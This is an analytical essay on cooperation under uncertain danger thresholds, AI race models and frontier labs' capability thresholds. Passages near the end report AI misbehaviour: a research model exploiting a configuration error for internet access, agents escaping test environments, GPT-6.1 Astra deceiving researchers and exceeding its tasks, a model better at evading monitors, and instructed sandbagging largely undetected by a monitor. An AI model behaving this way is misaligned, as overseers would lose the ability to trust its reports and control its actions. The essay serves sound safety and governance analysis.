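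Players can also make the slope steeper by punishing those who don't cooperate. For the range from 100 to 200, a fine of €0.80 for each costly chip a player withholds would close the gap between the chip's benefit and its price. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. A penalty like this works even if nobody knows where the threshold is, as long as the others can see who has broken the rules and are willing to impose it.

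### Warnings that arrive during the game

People in the chip game decide only once, whereas AI developers decide repeatedly, see some of what their rivals do and may learn more about the danger as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a game closer to the developers' situation.

In the experiment, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in every round. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of these uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range, by 70% for some groups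 and by 90% for others.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the 90% cut in uncertainty clearly raised contributions. It also seemed to improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each row this difference could be due to luck.

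The steepness condition helps to explain why the smaller cut failed. For a player with $20 left who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not, giving up a dollar costs only $0.55 on average, because a catastrophe would take 90% of that dollar anyway. With the original range, giving up the dollar lowers the player's expected loss by about $0.08. The reduction is $0.25 after the weaker warning, still less than the $0.55 cost, and $0.75 after the stronger one.

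Even with the stronger warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132, or $22 per player, that guaranteed safety. The groups' own targets were close to $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe that an extra $2 from each player would have removed.

However, uncertainty did less harm in this game than in the chip game. In the model by Hurlstone and colleagues, selfish players who face the widest range contribute about $11 per group, but the real groups contributed $101. Playing over several rounds may help, because people can see whether others are keeping their promises before they risk more of their own money. Rival AI developers could benefit in the same way if they can observe one another's restraint.

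A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested such a warning in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. The rules were similar, with tokens in place of dollars. Some groups first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

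These groups gave clearly more in total than groups that never received a warning, and about as much as groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start. But only five rounds remained, in which the five players could contribute at most 100 tokens. A group that had given 50 by the halfway point could therefore reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may help people avoid the threshold they first expected but come too late for them to avoid the nearer one.

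In the same study, uncertainty about the threshold did not always reduce contributions significantly. Groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens did not give significantly more than groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150. But when the threshold was higher, groups gave less if they knew only that it was between 100 and 200 than if they knew it was 150. The two ranges are equally wide, so width alone can't explain the difference.

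Part of the explanation may be that players must give up more to be safe at the higher threshold. An equal share of 150 tokens is 30 of a player's 40, which leaves only 10 to lose in a catastrophe. At the lower threshold a player still has 20 to lose, so each token given lowers the expected loss by twice as much. That reduction is still far too small to make giving worthwhile for a selfish player, yet the groups facing the lower range gave about as much as would have been best for the whole group. People sometimes cooperate when the theory predicts they won't, especially if the sacrifice is moderate.

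The same total contribution can leave a group less safe when the threshold is uncertain. A group that gives 110 tokens is certain to be safe if the threshold is 100, but has only a 60% chance if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150.

### What changes with AI developers

In the chip game, players' contributions are added together, so if one player gives five chips too few, others can give five more. AI developers can't make up for a rival's shortfall, because a single developer may cross the danger threshold however careful the others are.

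An agreement is fragile when one participant's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the 2012 experiment, two of the 200 players in the 20 groups that knew the threshold gave far less than they had pledged, and both players' groups failed. If each player is 99% reliable and every player must keep the agreement, a group of ten succeeds 90% of the time. The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage, since five developers with the same reliability would succeed 95% of the time. But if each were only 90% reliable, they would succeed 59% of the time.

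Restraint also means giving up private gains, and a developer that moves ahead can take business from those that stop. A hypothetical example shows that it still matters how steeply risk rises. Two developers are equally advanced, and taking the next step in capability would earn either one $3 billion and cost its rival $2 billion. A sharp threshold lies somewhere ahead. Once either developer crosses it, each faces an additional 10% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion.

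| Where the threshold lies | Both stop | Only one takes the step | Both take the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next step | $0 each | −$7 billion for the one that takes it, −$12 billion for its rival | −$9 billion each |
| Equally likely in any of the next five steps | $0 each | +$1 billion for the one that takes it, −$4 billion for its rival | −$1 billion each |

If both developers know that the threshold lies in the next step, neither wants to go first. Each would still follow if the other went, since losing $9 billion is better than losing $12 billion. This is a coordination game, so the developers need to trust or monitor each other. If the threshold could lie in any of five steps, the next one adds only $2 billion to each developer's expected loss. Each then gains by taking the step whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stopped. The dividing line is about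 3.3 steps, which is the possible loss of $10 billion divided by the private gain of $3 billion per step, as in the chip game.

Experience might narrow the range as the developers advance. Suppose they could tell after each step whether they had crossed the threshold. After two safe steps, only three possible locations would remain, the expected loss from the next step would be $3.3 billion, and neither developer would want to go first. But they would have had a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in those first two steps. If crossing has no visible effect, they learn nothing along the way and take all five steps.

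The example also assumes that the developers bear the losses, as the students did, but much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. If a step adds $10 billion to the world's expected loss and only $1 billion of that falls on the developer, the developer weighs that $1 billion against its profit. The total risk can therefore rise steeply while the developer's share of it barely rises. Where even the total risk rises gently, as in the forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics, self-interest gives a developer still less reason to stop at any particular point.

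### A model of two competing firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models several of these features mathematically. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a separate, fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

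A firm can either race at full speed or pace itself by advancing no faster than safety research. The outcome depends on three rates. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as profitable as it is under the real, changing rate.

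| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two equally advanced firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, even a firm that trusts its rival prefers to race. In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that waits for safety gives up much less growth.

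Pacing can be stable in this model without a sudden jump in danger. The hazard may jump as soon as capability gets ahead of safety, or it may start at zero and climb. In one example it climbs from zero in a straight line, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is high enough for pacing to be stable when the limits are 0.5 and 1. A sudden jump to a constant hazard of 0.9 would put the firms in the same region.

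Pacing can also fail because it starts too late. If capability is already far ahead of safety, a pause must be long, and the danger continues throughout it while profits stop growing. Once the gap passes a certain size, both firms prefer to keep racing despite the higher risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it releases a model. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. If the hazard is very low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and if the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. Between these levels, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay, which grows with the hazard. With the rates above and safety at half speed, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators,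 such as METR, inside the companies could help by making progress visible before release.

Both firms in the model always know how far safety has advanced and how far ahead of it they are. The model therefore leaves out the central difficulty of the chip game, which is uncertainty about where the danger begins. It shows that restraint is possible even when one firm alone can cause disaster, but it doesn't test whether firms would still hold back under that uncertainty.

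### Would states agree to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply game theory to two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It assumes a 15% chance that people lose control of the winning state's AI if that state raced, a figure based on surveys of researchers' opinions. The key quantity is C, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely.

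The paper's formulas give cutoffs for C when two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the more advanced state is very likely to win. If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A government that regards human extinction as more than nine times as bad as winning is good should pause on its own, provided it accepts the 15% figure.

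Unequal states can reach a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement may therefore depend mainly on persuading the weaker state to pause.

In this model, uncertainty makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues vary how hard it is to predict who will build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. When they double this uncertainty, the lowest value of C at which a joint pause can hold falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, because cutting corners on safety gives a smaller advantage when the result of a race depends largely on luck. This doesn't conflict with the laboratory results, because the students were uncertain about where the danger began, not about who would win.

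Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government's estimate of C has passed 1.6. The states in the model also have only two choices, so it can't show how far states would go if they could advance in small steps and were unsure which step was dangerous.

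### When nobody knows the odds

The students at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody has such a range for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

With AI, unknown odds could matter in a different way, because developers may disagree about them. Suppose one of the two developers is sure the threshold lies in the next step, while the other thinks it is equally likely to lie in any of the next five. The first would stop if its rival did. The second expects to gain $1 billion by going ahead alone, so it takes the step, and the first then does better to follow. In the chip game, cautious players could compensate for an optimistic one by buying more chips, but a cautious developer cannot compensate for a rival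 that can cross the threshold alone, so the more optimistic developer's choice determines whether both go ahead.

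## Company thresholds and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Developers who disagree about where the danger begins could still agree on a measurable level of capability at which they all stop or add safeguards. The leading companies already have such levels in their safety policies, though each sets its own. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the top level for hacking in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

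### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

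In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model meets at least one of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working attack code for them (zero-day exploits), in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
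- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Neither definition contains a number, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the test results and makes a recommendation, and top management decides.

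### What moved Astra's rating

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after a few days of testing the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

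The first evidence came from benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

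OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to offer any ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra broke into the official version after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

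Other tests compared Astra with Sol, which OpenAI rates as High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and devices | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that which helps contain OpenAI's models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 69% | 99% |

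These are large gains, but they don't show a natural boundary between High and Critical. Astra may not meet the first condition if we read it strictly. OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, fewer than the "many" in the condition. Irregular, which ran the first two tests in the table, saw no success against fully hardened targets. But OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, because attackers may find better ways to use a model. On that view, a cautious company should apply the higher rating before the proof is complete.

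### Did OpenAI halt development?

On 7 August OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. The company attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter rules.

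OpenAI slowed down considerably but did not stop completely. It can argue that the promise to halt did not apply until it confirmed the Critical rating, and that it had specified its safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. Its record is weaker on another promise from 2025, to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August the company still said it would make that update, so it was working out the safeguards for a Critical model while training one.

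Much earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had objected that OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI used the same phrase when it approved Astra for release.

At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work as well. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

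The share of requests that succeed thus fell by about four-fifths, from 41% on Sol to 8.5% on Astra. That is a big improvement against an attacker who tries once. If an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks and the results are independent, at least one still works 59% of the time on Astra, compared with more than 99% on Sol. OpenAI adds filters and account checks to stop some of the jailbreaks that work on the model. It also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for, and estimates that this kind of monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

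### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it let teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet.

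OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the most advanced models now practise on stored copies of web pages. This limits what the models can reach, which reduces the risk however capable they are.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

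OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical capability rating because the company trusted the safeguards and the model's behaviour. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, without citing any new level of capability. The capability rating did not settle either release decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It has the same Critical rating in cybersecurity as its predecessor, although OpenAI considers it more capable at hacking. Critical is the top of the scale, so further progress in hacking can't lead to a higher rating. The system card that Zvi quotes reports that the new model is better at evading monitors in some tests, and that OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals after finding that it was easier to jailbreak.

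### Anthropic's levels and its dropped pledge

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly rates GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical in biology. A High model helps people with basic technical training make known threats. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself.

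The two companies' best models thus seem to lie between the same two kinds of danger, but nobody can say which model is closer to the upper one, because the companies word their levels differently and don't run all the same tests.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, the new version does not commit it to pausing.

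OpenAI has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. But it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These exceptions make sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, since pausing alone may set it far back and barely reduce the total danger. But they also make each company's restraint depend on what it believes about the others. A company that wrongly thinks a rival has crossed a line might relax its own safeguards, and the rival could then relax its own in response.

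### Why developers measure capability instead of risk

A developer can test a model's capability before anyone outside the company has used it. To estimate risk, the developer also has to predict how many people will attack, whether they will get access and how good the victims' defences will be. These are hard to predict because criminals hide their plans and defences change after the release. A clear capability threshold is also harder to argue away. If staff have agreed in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards once it solves a particular test, a manager who wants to release it can less easily avoid them by assuming that few people would misuse it.

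But capability thresholds also rest on judgement. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model is Critical in biology. It set the pass marks for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scored 0.60 would be than one that scored 0.40.

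OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for dangers that can be measured, so the need to measure also affects which dangers it tracks. It handles political persuasion under other policies, and it keeps nuclear weapons in a less strict category, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the case for the alternative, a risk threshold, which directly defines how much risk is too much. For example, the threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this approach more principled, because it addresses what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds,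 and rely mainly on those capability thresholds for decisions.

The criticism of OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" supports the first part of this advice, because a company that never states an acceptable level of risk can't show that its safeguards are sufficient. The main objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable. When experts and forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a large man-made epidemic, the middle half of their answers varied by a factor of up to 200.

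The effect of bad estimates depends on the shape of the risk curve. A hypothetical company decides that its model may add at most $100 million a year to the expected loss from cyberattacks. It estimates that 200 attackers will get past its safeguards, each will make five attempts a year, and each successful attack will cost $20 million. The chance that an attempt succeeds can then be at most 0.5%. On the S-shaped curve from the made-up cyberattack example, that corresponds to a capability score of 94.7.

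If the true number of attackers could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the right threshold could be anywhere from 97.1 to 92.4. Because the curve is so steep, this hundredfold uncertainty moves the threshold by less than five points, or five months of progress in the example. If the chance of success rose in proportion to the score, the same uncertainty would move the threshold by a factor of a hundred. So the method of Koessler and colleagues should work better for harms that rise steeply, as a completed network attack may, than for harms that rise gradually, as in the epidemic forecasts.

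### The law defines a harm, not a probability

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

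These figures are far lower than OpenAI's. A cyberattack that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under the California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and its European counterpart, but it still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

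The law specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so it doesn't set a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the same disaster might both be "material", though their expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand. The law leaves companies to choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

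### How large should a safety margin be?

A company that waits until a test shows that its model has reached the danger threshold may be too late, because the model can improve between tests. The company threshold has to be lower, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. If capability doubles every d months and the company tests every t months, capability can grow between tests by a factor of

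2^(t/d)

Tests can also understate what a model can do. If the true level may be e times the measured one, the company threshold should be no higher than

lowest plausible danger threshold / (e × 2^(t/d))

The table gives the growth alone, before any test error.

| Time between tests | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | × 1.7 | × 2.8 |
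| 8 months | × 4 | × 16 |

Suppose that the danger might begin at a time horizon of 40 hours, and that the horizon doubles every four months. To act before the horizon reaches 40 hours, a company that tests every three months should act at 24 hours, and one that tests every eight months should act at 10. If the tests might understate the horizon by a factor of 1.5, these thresholds fall to 16 hours and less than 7. If the company also needs a month to install safeguards, a three-month gap between tests allows four months of growth, in which the horizon doubles.

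OpenAI's two levels provide a rough margin of this kind, since High is supposed to give the company time to prepare for Critical. A little under seven months passed between the first High rating in cybersecurity and the first Critical one. If capability doubles every four months, it grows slightly more than threefold in that time. OpenAI had time to strengthen its safeguards before the Critical rating, but not to finish updating its framework.

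Test error can matter more than the gap between tests. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, which is 5.5 times as much, or almost ten months of growth. To allow for both this error and a three-month gap, the company in the example would have to act at about 4 hours, a level that leading models passed long ago. A more precise test would raise this threshold much more than monthly tests, which would raise it only to about 6 hours.

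Refusals are one cause of error in measuring capability. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between 63% and 90%, so it could be above or below the experts' score.

A model could also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. These results give no sign that Astra sandbags unless told to, but OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

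### Jumps and ceilings

The margin covers only the growth that the company expects. If a new model arrives j months ahead of the trend, capability grows between tests by a factor of

2^((t + j)/d)

With tests every three months and capability doubling every four months, a jump worth one extra year of progress multiplies capability by 13 between tests, far more than the 1.7 the company allowed for. A jump worth ten extra years would multiply it by more than a billion, and no usable margin could cover that. Jumps that large are rare, but some reasoning models arrived about a year ahead of the older trend.

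A jump can happen without a new model. Two changes of settings nearly tripled Sol's score on a set of puzzles, so a company that had tested Sol with the old settings would have badly underestimated it. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by calling for new tests when a significant change in how people can use a model makes the old results outdated. But the company can't test changes that users invent after the release.

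It is harder to notice that a test has reached its ceiling, because the score looks precise. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but not how much higher. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and the company has promised to stop at a horizon of 24 hours. A model that solves every task might have a horizon of 20 hours or 60, so the company can't tell whether it has broken its promise.

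OpenAI had already retired two of the tests it used to identify High models, because the best models had reached the top scores. Harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", long enough for capability to grow 2.4-fold, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in every run. A company therefore has to start building the next test while its models still fail the current one.

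### A threshold that rivals can check

A company that uses a threshold only for itself can rely on private tests and its own judgement, but if several companies agree to stop at the same threshold, each needs to know whether the others have kept the agreement. They can't check this from ratings such as Critical, because OpenAI bases them partly on unpublished tests, withholds details of the flaws that Astra found, and weighs the evidence as a whole. A rival could in good faith reach a different rating from the same evidence.

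A number is easier to check, but only if the companies also agree on how to produce it. Suppose they had promised to stop at 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, so the same model would be below the limit in one test and above it in the other. The companies would have to agree in advance on the software, the budget and the level of reasoning effort. They would probably do best to choose the set-up that gives the highest score, since an attacker would use it too.

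Developers would also need precise measurements to check whether rivals were keeping to a shared threshold. If the agreed limit were a time horizon of 24 hours and a rival's model was estimated at 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66, nobody could prove whether the rival had complied. Developers would then lack the clear link between restraint and safety that helped players cooperate in the laboratory games.

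Secret test questions stop developers from training on the answers, but rivals then have to trust whoever holds the questions. An outside body such as AISI could run the same hidden tests on every company's models. It would need access to unreleased models, because a company could otherwise keep a more capable one in-house and submit a weaker one. OpenAI gave Irregular and AISI early access to Astra, which shows such testing is practical. But AISI had too little time to complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, and OpenAI released the model anyway.
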